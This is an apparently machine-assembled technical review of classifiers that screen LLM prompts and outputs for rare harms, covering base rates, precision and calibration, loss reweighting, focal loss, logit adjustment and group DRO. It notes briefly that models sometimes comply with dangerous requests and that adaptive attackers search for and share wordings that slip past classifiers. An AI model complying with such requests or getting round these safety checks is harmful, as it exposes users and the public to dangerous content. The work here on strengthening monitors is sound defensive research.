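# Robust classifiers for rare harmful AI outputs under subgroup imbalance and distribution shift

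## Why rare harmful outputs are hard to detect

Companies train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse dangerous requests. The models sometimes comply anyway, so most large developers also check prompts and outputs with separate software. A harm classifier is a model in that software that scores how harmful a prompt, an output or a whole exchange is. If the score is high, the system may block the answer, cut it off partway, or send the exchange to a slower check or a human reviewer.

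Rare harmful outputs are hard to detect mainly because nearly all traffic is harmless. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, can be tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thinking. These are signs of distress in users rather than harmful outputs, but the detection problem is much the same. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%.

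### Where the classifier sits

A classifier that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the LLM does any computation, but whether harm follows also depends on the response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven LLMs and used another LLM to judge 41,944 responses. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses complied with a malicious intent. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs. This is partly because two of the four source datasets use "malicious" to mean prompt injection (text meant to override a system's instructions), which is different from a request for something dangerous. That definition less easily explains the differences between models. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response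 from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A label based on the prompt alone cannot capture this variation between models.

A classifier that sees only the output has the opposite weakness, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved to a classifier on the whole exchange. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the exchange in batches as the LLM generates the response. Long conversations add a similar problem because signs of risk can be scattered across many ordinary-looking messages, as OpenAI notes. The check does not have to wait for a finished answer. Mishra and colleagues found that about the first third of a response carried most of the usable signal, although they scored fixed portions of text and did not run a live system that stops answers.

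Compute also limits which classifiers a developer can run. A guard model is a harm classifier built from a separate language model, and running one on every exchange takes a lot of compute. An activation probe is a much smaller harm classifier whose input is the monitored LLM's internal activations, numbers the LLM has already computed. Developers often use a classifier that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that summarises current practice, OpenAI guards its GPT-5 thinking models against biological misuse with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model, and the two cover user messages, calls to outside tools and final outputs.

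### From a score to a decision

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's probes usually turn a classifier's raw score into a decision. A function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the exchange if that value exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ produces fewer false flags but more misses.

Say that at some threshold the classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones.

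| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| False negative rate | share of harmful exchanges that it misses | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| False positive rate | share of benign exchanges that it flags | about 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful | 95 of about 1,095, or 9% |
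| Accuracy | share of all exchanges that it classifies correctly | 99.90% |

More than nine flags in ten are wrong, from a classifier whose error rates look excellent. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, with π for the base rate:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Precision depends on π, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because each is measured within a single class. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 benign exchanges, the same classifier would make about 475 correct flags and, on average, half a false one, for a precision of 99.9%. To reach even 50% precision on the live traffic, its false positive rate would have to fall about tenfold, to under one benign exchange in 10,000. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick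 ones. False flags also make the total number of flags a poor estimate of how many exchanges are harmful. On the live traffic, the total is about eleven times the true number.

At this base rate, accuracy can favor the worse classifier. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give card fraud as an example. If 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, a program that never reports fraud is 99.8% accurate. In the worked example, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the one that catches 95 harmful exchanges.

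Even on a balanced test set, a single accuracy figure does not show whether a classifier flags too many benign items or misses too many harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on seven benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Whether a miss or a false flag is worse depends on how much harm each does. Hu writes the expected loss as (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate, where λ is the number of false flags that are as bad as one miss. In the worked example, the classifier catches 95 harmful outputs but raises 1,000 false flags, so using it gives a lower loss than having no classifier only if λ exceeds about 10.5. That tradeoff is clearly worthwhile for requests about pathogens, but it may well not be for mild rudeness.

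Developers weigh these trade-offs in different ways when they set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The first threshold can be much looser if a flag only sends an exchange to a second check. In the final version of their system, a probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%. That 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false positive rate is at most roughly 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. Despite the smaller weight, one miss counts roughly as much as 1,000 false positives at a base rate of 0.01%, because harmful exchanges are so rare that one miss raises the miss rate about 10,000 times as much as one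 false positive raises the false positive rate.

### Ranking and calibration

A comparison at one threshold can mislead, since a different threshold might reverse it. Researchers therefore also measure how well a classifier ranks harmful cases above benign ones. One such measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is approximately the average of the precision values obtained by setting the threshold at each harmful case's score in turn. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give a value close to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.05 can be poor or good depending on the base rate. In the test set of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.56% of pairs were harmful, a fine-tuned version of the guard model Llama Guard scored 0.052 when it received only the prompt, barely better than chance, and 0.885 when it also received the response.

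The older alternative, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. Suppose all 100 harmful exchanges rank just below the 1,000 highest-scoring benign ones. AUROC is then 0.999, while AUPRC is about 0.05. Both values are correct, but AUPRC is low because a reviewer working down the list from the top would read 1,000 harmless exchanges before reaching a harmful one.

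A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the exchanges it scores 0.9 are harmful. A well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at detection. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but the highest miss rate. Hu cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by rescaling each model's scores with one constant, without changing any decisions. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.9 was correct on data with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, the same score means about a 0.09% probability of harm when only 0.01% of cases are harmful, even if each class looks exactly as it did in training.

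### Training on the average

Rarity does its damage during training as well as in the evaluation. The ordinary practice is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples:

minimise (1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* is its label and *f* is the classifier. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Kramár and colleagues train their probes with this loss and weight every example equally.

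If the training data had the proportions of the worked example, harmful cases would carry 0.01% of the weight in the average loss. If the classifier wrongly assigned a probability of 1% to five cases of a rare harm, each would have a loss of about 4.6, for a total of about 23. An improvement of 0.000023 in the loss on each benign exchange would cancel that out, so ERM can produce a classifier that fails on the rare harm almost completely. A flexible model may fit both the benign exchanges and the rare harm, but fitting the rare harm barely lowers the average loss. Developers can change the proportions by collecting or synthesising more harmful examples. They can also use reweighting to multiply the loss on rare examples, or minimise the loss of the worst predefined subgroup, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

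### Failures inside a good average

A subgroup is a labelled slice of the data, such as a harm category, a dialect or an input format. Researchers usually split each slice into harmful and benign examples, so "benign exchanges in dialect A" and "harmful exchanges in dialect A" count as two subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

Suppose that 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges above are common harms, of which the classifier catches 95%, and 5 are a rare harm, of which it catches 20%. It flags about 90 of the common cases and 1 of the rare ones, so overall recall is about 91%. If it missed the rare harm entirely, overall recall would still be about 90%, a difference that would be easy to miss on a dashboard. Yet the rare harm might matter most, for example if the rare cases are requests about nerve agents and the common ones are insults.

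Splitting the figures by category is of limited help because five cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. If the classifier catches one of the five, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from under 1% to about 72%. A million exchanges are therefore too few to distinguish a classifier that misses nearly all cases of this harm from one that catches most of them.

False flags can also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose that speakers of one dialect send 2% of the traffic and have a false positive rate of 1%, while everyone else has a rate of 0.05%. Per million outputs, there are about 200 false flags on the dialect's traffic and 490 on the rest. The overall false positive rate is 0.069%, lower than the 0.1% in the original example, but the dialect's speakers are twenty times as likely to be wrongly blocked and receive 29% of all wrongful blocks. If harm is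 equally common in both groups and recall is 95% in each, about 16% of flags on the other traffic are correct, compared with fewer than 1% of flags on the dialect's traffic.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally better than AUROC for rare classes. AUPRC gives more weight to correcting ranking mistakes among high-scoring cases, which tend to come from subgroups where positives are common, so it can favor those subgroups. They prove that if a model is calibrated on one subgroup and positives there become rare enough, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly involve only cases from the other subgroup. In their simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC widened the performance gap between the groups. Results on real tabular datasets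 were mixed where the groups' base rates were close, and clearer where they were far apart. AUPRC is still useful for rare harms, but evaluators also need separate figures for each subgroup.

### Four ways the traffic can change

These numbers hold only if the traffic stays as it was when the developer measured it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. MIT defines it formally as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, *p*(*x*, *y*). For harm classifiers, there are four cases that call for different remedies.

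A changed base rate is the mildest form of distribution shift. Harm becomes more or less common, but harmful and benign exchanges each look the same as before. Recall and the false positive rate therefore hold steady while precision changes. If harmful exchanges drop from 100 per million to 10, precision falls from 9% to under 1%, and if they increase to 1,000, it rises to about 49%. A developer who knows the new base rate can recalibrate the scores and move the threshold without retraining.

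When the mix of known subgroups changes, a classifier's average performance changes even if its performance within each subgroup stays the same. If the rare harm grows from 5 of the 100 cases to 50, overall recall drops from 91% to under 58%. If the dialect grows from 2% of traffic to 20%, false flags rise from 690 to 2,400. A developer who has measured performance on each subgroup well can calculate these changes in advance and train the classifier for them.

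Earlier measurements do not cover new harm categories or formats. A new format might be a conversation that becomes dangerous over several turns, or a request inside a prompt of a million tokens (word fragments). The same problem arises when a policy change forbids text that used to count as benign. Coverage gaps can be large even in finished products. ShieldGemma, a Google guard model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in Hu's test.

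A classifier's past performance predicts its future performance least well when an adaptive attacker changes their inputs in response to what the classifier blocks. Unlike in the other cases, the traffic then depends on the classifier, and retraining the classifier changes the next attack. An attacker who finds one wording that passes can also reuse and share it, so a false negative rate of 5% does not mean that an attacker fails 95% of the time.

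A classifier that performs better on known subgroups should also perform better when the mix of those subgroups changes, because its overall performance is roughly an average of its subgroup performance, weighted by each subgroup's share. This doesn't guarantee better performance on a new kind of harm or against an attacker looking for outputs the classifier misses.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

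Theory can prove what a training method does under stated assumptions, including when the method cannot help. Controlled experiments change only the method, so they can show whether it caused a gain on the datasets used. An audit measures a finished classifier on items the auditor picked, often hard ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic. In red-teaming, people try to defeat the system, and any failure they find proves that the system can fail. If they find none, that is evidence only about what those people could find in the time they had. Red-teamers also tend to find few failures, which makes classifiers hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues report 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries for their exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the failure rates were equal, we would still expect only about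 4 of those 15 failures in the smaller batch, so the difference could be due to chance. Only deployment data comes from the real mix of users, but it is poor for measuring recall because developers seldom label traffic that nothing flagged.

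## Theory: reweighting and resampling a rare class

The simplest remedies for a rare class change how much each training example counts. Developers can reweight the examples, repeat the harmful ones, or discard some of the benign ones. Related methods, such as focal loss and logit adjustment, change the loss function or the score itself. In theory, if the classifier is flexible enough and has enough data, most of these popular methods move the threshold for flagging an exchange without changing which exchanges rank as most harmful.

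### The five methods

Let *p* be the probability of harm that a classifier assigns to an exchange. The logit, *z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), puts the same score on an unbounded scale. The running example is a training set of 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, so the base rate π is 1%.

| Method | Formula or procedure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | −*w* log *p* for a harmful example, −log(1 − *p*) for a benign one | the loss on each harmful example |
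| Oversampling | show each harmful example *w* times as often | how often harmful examples appear |
| Undersampling | keep every harmful example and a random 1/*w* of the benign ones | the number of benign examples |
| Focal loss | −(1 − *pₜ*)^γ log *pₜ*, where *pₜ* is the probability given to the correct label | the balance between easy and hard examples |
| Logit adjustment | after training, use *z* + τ log((1 − π)/π); or compute the training loss from *z* − τ log((1 − π)/π) | the score |

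In the example, a weight of 99 on the harmful class gives the two classes equal influence. Oversampling the harmful class by a factor of 99 has the same average effect but spreads it more evenly over training. A random batch of 32 examples contains no harmful ones about 72% of the time, so weighting alone produces many updates that carry no information about harm and a few very large ones. Group-balanced sampling avoids this by drawing batches with equal numbers from every subgroup. Undersampling the benign class by a factor of 99 leaves 100 examples of each class, which saves a lot of compute but discards 9,800 benign examples.

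*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for a detector that scored about 100,000 locations in each image, only a few of which contained an object. Without it, each easy background location added a tiny loss, but together these outweighed the loss on the objects. With γ = 2, focal loss cuts the loss a hundredfold on an example whose correct label already has a probability of 0.9, and at most fourfold on one below 0.5. The formula doesn't take into account which class is rare, so it helps the rare class only because most easy examples belong to the common one.

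*Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) proposed correcting a classifier's scores for class frequency. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains. A classifier's probability for a class is proportional to how typical the input is of that class, multiplied by how common the class was in training. Dividing by the class's training frequency removes the effect of rarity. On the logit scale, this means subtracting the log of that frequency, multiplied by a strength τ that is 1 for a full correction.

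### What a weight does to an ideal classifier

Suppose that a fraction η of exchanges like *x* are truly harmful, and that the model can assign any probability to *x* without affecting its other predictions. With a weight of *w* on the harmful class, the expected loss at *x* is

−*w* η log *p* − (1 − η) log(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × η / (1 − η)

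and taking logarithms of both sides gives

logit(*p*) = logit(η) + log *w*

The weight adds the same constant, ln *w*, to every logit. This preserves the order of the exchanges, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change. With *w* = 99, the constant is about 4.6. An exchange with a 1% probability of harm has odds of 1 to 99. The weight multiplies those odds by 99, which makes them even, so a score of 0.01 becomes 0.5.

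| True probability of harm | Score after training with *w* = 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

A developer who flags everything above 0.5 now flags every exchange with a true probability of harm above 1%. Training without weights and setting the threshold at 0.01 would flag the same exchanges. In *Class-Weighted Classification*, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) prove the general rule that, with weights *q*₀ on benign and *q*₁ on harmful examples, the best possible classifier flags an exchange when η exceeds *q*₀ / (*q*₀ + *q*₁), which is 1/100 here.

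Oversampling and undersampling also multiply the odds of harm in the training data by *w*, so in the ideal case they produce the same scores as weighting. Logit adjustment with τ = 1 also adds log 99. A team that sets its threshold to reach a fixed refusal rate on real conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did, would gain nothing from any of these four methods.

Unlike reweighting, focal loss treats the two classes symmetrically. Minimising it exactly does not change the ranking or the decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it raises low scores. With γ = 2, a true probability of 0.01 becomes a score of about 0.15. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that these scores are unreliable as probabilities and gives a transformation that recovers the true ones. A weighted classifier is easier to correct, by subtracting log *w* from each logit.

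The equivalence also suggests that class balance is a poor reason for choosing a weight. Weighting harmful examples by 99 because they make up 1% of the training set treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false flags. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false flags, and live traffic has the same base rate, the threshold should be 1/11 rather than 1/100. Xu, Dan and colleagues show that a wrong weight causes a loss that no amount of data removes. This loss is at most proportional to the gap between the wrong and right thresholds, multiplied by the share of exchanges whose true probability lies between them, so it is small when few exchanges fall in that range.

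Post-hoc logit adjustment assumes that the classifier was well calibrated on its training data, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. It also assumes that each class looks the same in use as in training, which *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions for rare classes with little data. This second assumption fails when a new kind of harm appears. Weighting doesn't help there either, because a category with no training examples contributes nothing to the loss at any weight.

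### When weighting does more

Unlike in the ideal case, weights can change a real classifier's ranking as well as its threshold. One reason is that the classifier may have limited flexibility. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, and the weights determine where the errors fall. An activation probe that computes a weighted sum of activations is similarly limited. If one direction in the activations best identifies insults and another best identifies requests about nerve agents, a large weight on the nerve-agent examples can tilt the probe toward the second direction.

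Small samples are another departure, and here weights can make the classifier worse. With *w* = 99, one benign exchange mislabelled as harmful has as much influence as 99 correctly labelled benign ones. Xu, Dan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the classifier's excess loss that grows in proportion to the sum of the weights. The actual excess loss may grow more slowly, but the bound is consistent with the concern that large weights make a classifier depend heavily on a few examples.

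Weights also change the course of training. Lin and colleagues found that training with ordinary cross-entropy failed until they set the initial probability of an object to 0.01. The detector then reached an average precision (a ranking measure close to AUPRC) of 30.2. The best class weight raised this to 31.1, and focal loss raised it to 34.0, which is too large a gain for a shifted threshold to explain. But a weight of 0.999 on objects and 0.001 on background, roughly what an imbalance of 1 to 1,000 would suggest, cut average precision to 25.1. With focal loss, the best setting gave objects a third of the weight of background.

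Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, made a broader comparison on a task far from text moderation, identifying cell types from gene activity. They fine-tuned three pretrained models using six losses in 162 training runs. Average AUPRC on the rare types was 0.712 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.728 with inverse-frequency weights, 0.734 with a gentler weighting scheme and 0.700 with logit adjustment. Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types but had the lowest precision of the six losses, and they attribute this mainly to a shifted threshold.

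The rare types with the fewest training examples gained most from changing the loss. But Dong and Zhong measured each type's gain using whichever of the six losses did best on it, which inflates the gains for small classes because their results are noisier. Four rare types remained almost undetectable with every loss. The evidence is also indirect for harm classifiers because the datasets had 11 to 18 classes, and with more than two classes a weight can change the ranking even in the ideal case.

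### Why weights fade in large networks

A large network can often classify every training example correctly. The weights assigned to examples then lose much of their influence, since no errors remain to trade off against each other. This effect depends on how gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting parameters to lower the loss, behaves after that point.

Consider a linear classifier that already separates the two classes. Write *s* for the overall size of its parameters and *m* for an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. The cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + exp(−*sm*)), which is close to exp(−*sm*) when *sm* is large. Increasing *s* lowers the loss on every example, so there is no best finite value and *s* keeps growing. A weight changes the loss to

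*w* exp(−*sm*) = exp(−*s*(*m* − log *w* / *s*))

This is the loss of an unweighted example that lies closer to the boundary by log *w* / *s*. With *w* = 99, the shift is 0.46 when *s* is 10 and 0.0046 when *s* is 1,000. As training continues, the shift approaches zero and only the examples nearest the boundary matter. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the boundary approaches the max-margin separator, the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. That separator depends on where the examples are, so repeating or reweighting them doesn't change it.

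Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary, nonlinear networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the true classes overlapped, made no meaningful difference because the network could still fit every label.

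Networks trained with 17 different weightings also agreed on 82% of individual test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated relative to the 78% because each weighting's prediction was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

In an imbalanced version of the experiment, which is closer to the problem of rare harm, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and then weighted the loss to compensate. Removing examples shifted the network's predictions toward the larger class, and the weights did not reverse the shift. Undersampling the common class is therefore not equivalent to weighting once a network separates its training data, because undersampling removes some of the points that determine the boundary. Oversampling only duplicates points, so its effect should fade in the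 limit, as the effect of weighting does.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the networks with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a mathematical reason in the linear case. They bound the distance from the max-margin direction after *t* steps by a constant divided by log *t*, and the weights affect only the constant. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves the bound. They also show that if the training data can't be separated, the weights continue to determine the solution however long training lasts. The weights probably still matter in a guard model that a developer fine-tunes briefly,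 but their effect then depends on when training stops.

Developers can also keep the parameters from growing by adding their squared size to the loss. This L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't limit parameter size, did not. With an L2 penalty, however, a weight's influence depends on the penalty's strength, which developers normally choose for other reasons, so moving the threshold after training is more predictable.

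### The general result and its assumptions

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training. Its definition of generalised reweighting covers any method that assigns each example a weight at every step and minimises the weighted average loss, including fixed class weights and group DRO.

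The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights, so training from a given starting point can reach only some settings of the parameters. If no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one reachable setting fits every label. ERM and any weighting that drives the training error to zero must therefore converge to that setting. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

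Zhai and colleagues prove that the difference also disappears in very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. Classification is harder because the parameters grow without limit, and the unregularised result holds only for linear models. For wide networks, they add a small L2 penalty and show that if training error is still close to zero, the network makes the same decisions as a max-margin classifier on every input far enough from the boundary. A penalty strong enough to change the outcome must also noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

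The paper's title is broader than these theorems, which assume a linear or extremely wide, fully connected network and training without early stopping. Several also require the weights on the training examples to settle at positive values. Wide-network theory describes models whose internal features barely change during training, so it may fit a fine-tuned guard model poorly. It fits a linear probe on fixed activations better, provided that the probe uses more activations than there are training examples. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting with early stopping beats ERM on some easy tasks. They base their claim that it brings no significant gain in real applications on other researchers' benchmarks.

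Zhai and colleagues suggest better starting points, more data and different losses. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies one such loss, which falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Weighting an example is then roughly like dividing its margin by a fixed factor, however large the parameters become, so the weight's effect doesn't fade. Zhai and colleagues also recommend logit adjustment, but they note that an added constant changes the path of training and not its endpoint. On well-separated data, adding a constant to the logit inside an exponential loss is the same as multiplying the loss by a weight, so the effect of logit adjustment during training should fade too, although the effect of adjusting logits after training does not.

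### The limit set by the number of rare examples

If reweighting can't supply what is missing, perhaps a cleverer method could. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit that applies to every method. In their setting, each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the only assumption about the two classes is that their densities change gradually. The training data contain *n*min examples of the rare class and many more of the common one, and the test gives both classes equal weight. Excess error is how much worse a method does than the best possible classifier. For any method, there is some pair of classes for which the expected excess error is at least

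(1/600) × *n*min^(−1/3)

The bound does not depend on the number of common examples. Even a developer who knew exactly what benign exchanges look like would still need harmful examples to tell whether a given input is more typical of harmful exchanges. The bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of rare examples, so halving it takes eight times as many.

Chatterji and colleagues show that undersampling matches this rate. Their method discards common examples until the classes are equal, divides the range of inputs into about *n*min^(1/3) bins, and predicts the majority label in each bin. Its excess error is at most a constant times *n*min^(−1/3), so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. With 100 rare examples, the lower bound on excess error is only 0.04 percentage points,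 so the result is much more useful for predicting how error falls as examples accumulate than for predicting how large it is.

The bound for a rare class holds whether or not the two classes overlap. Overlap matters in a different case, where one group of users is rare but the same inputs have the same correct labels in both groups. A dialect is a possible example. If the overlap between the groups' inputs is τ (a new use of the symbol), running from 0 for none to 1 for identical groups, the lower bound becomes

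(1/200) × (*n*min(2 − τ) + *n*maj τ)^(−1/3)

where *n*maj is the number of examples from the common group. With 1,000 rare and 100,000 common examples, an overlap of 0.001 makes the sum in brackets about 2,100, nearly all of it from the rare group. An overlap of 0.5 makes it 51,500, and the bound falls by a factor of almost three. So when groups barely overlap, rare examples again set the limit and undersampling is optimal up to a constant. When they overlap a lot, undersampling may throw away useful data.

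An experiment on cat and dog images followed the predicted pattern. Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images, and trained networks with weighted losses and early stopping. Adding only dog images raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cat images raised it little or not at all.

The equal weight on both classes is a serious limitation for harm classifiers. They need a very low false positive rate, and they learn to recognize unusual but harmless exchanges from benign examples. Undersampling in the running example leaves 100 benign examples, and a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 3%. Developers can use the discarded examples to set the threshold, but the classifier is not trained on them.

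### What pretrained features change

The worst case also assumes that nothing is known about the data beyond gradual change. Under that assumption, the amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of input dimensions. The corresponding upper bound from Xu, Dan and colleagues falls as *n*^(−1/(2 + *d*)), where *n* is the total number of examples and *d* is the number of dimensions. At *d* = 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. Classifiers that learn from a few hundred harmful examples must therefore exploit some further structure.

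A pretrained language model may already represent two requests for a poison similarly, even if they share few words, so that one labelled example is informative about many others. The lower bound doesn't rule out large gains from pretraining. Chatterji and colleagues list cases in which undersampling does poorly. On MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, undersampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, against 78.0% for the best method.

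Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested how much unused information about rare classes a network's features contain. They trained image classifiers with a form of logit adjustment, then retrained only the final layer on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 6.9 percentage points on one large dataset and 9.8 on another, although the first gain involved a tradeoff with overall accuracy. This retraining corrected for rarity twice, through the balanced batches and the adjusted loss, so part of the improvement may again be a shift in the decision boundary.

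## Theory: training for the worst subgroup

With fixed weights, a developer must guess in advance which subgroups will be hard to classify. Group DRO instead increases the weight during training on the predefined subgroup with the highest current loss. Its guarantee covers one kind of distribution shift, a change in the proportions of the subgroups seen in training.

### The objective and its guarantee

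Suppose the training data consist of *m* labelled subgroups, and let *L_g*(*f*) be the average loss of classifier *f* on subgroup *g*. ERM minimises the average of these losses, weighted by each subgroup's share of the training data. Group DRO minimises the largest one:

minimise over *f* the value of max over *g* of *L_g*(*f*)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this objective to large neural networks. They start from a different goal, which is to do well on every possible mix of the subgroups. Let *q_g* be the share of subgroup *g* in future traffic. The loss on that traffic is Σ *q_g* *L_g*(*f*), a weighted average of the subgroup losses. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the traffic comes from the worst subgroup. Therefore

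max over all mixes *q* of Σ *q_g* *L_g*(*f*) = max over *g* of *L_g*(*f*)

If the losses on three subgroups are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, a mix of 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.38, and no mix has a loss above 1.2. Lowering the worst subgroup's loss lowers the maximum loss across all mixes.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which the subgroups are patients who had different combinations of tests, and the mix of subgroups changes when doctors start ordering different tests. For a harm classifier, the mix might change because a scam becomes popular or a product launches in a new country. If harmful and benign examples form separate subgroups, a change in the base rate of harm also changes the mix.

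### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the classifier and the subgroup weights together. The weights start out equal, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a subgroup at random, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply the subgroup's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the subgroup's weight.

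An algorithm can also update all the weights at once from the current loss on each subgroup. The method in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) does this every few steps. Each subgroup's new weight is proportional to *q_g* exp(η *L_g*), where *q_g* is its old weight and *L_g* is its current loss. With η = 1 and equal starting weights, the three losses above give the following new weights.

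| Loss | exp(loss) | Weight after one update | After two updates | After five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.011 |
| 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.985 |

After one update, the hardest subgroup has three times the weight of the easiest. The last two columns assume constant losses, but in real training the hardest subgroup's loss should start to fall. Its weight falls more slowly than its loss, because each weight depends on the sum of that subgroup's past losses. A smaller η makes the weights change more gradually. With η = 0.1, the first update gives weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.36.

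If η is too large, nearly all the weight can end up on one subgroup. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes this failure on small datasets of medical scans, where one subgroup had only five training examples, and adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward equality. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, consider capping each weight instead. With ten subgroups and a cap of 0.2, the classifier trains on the average loss of the five worst subgroups, so a single subgroup that it can't learn doesn't dominate training.

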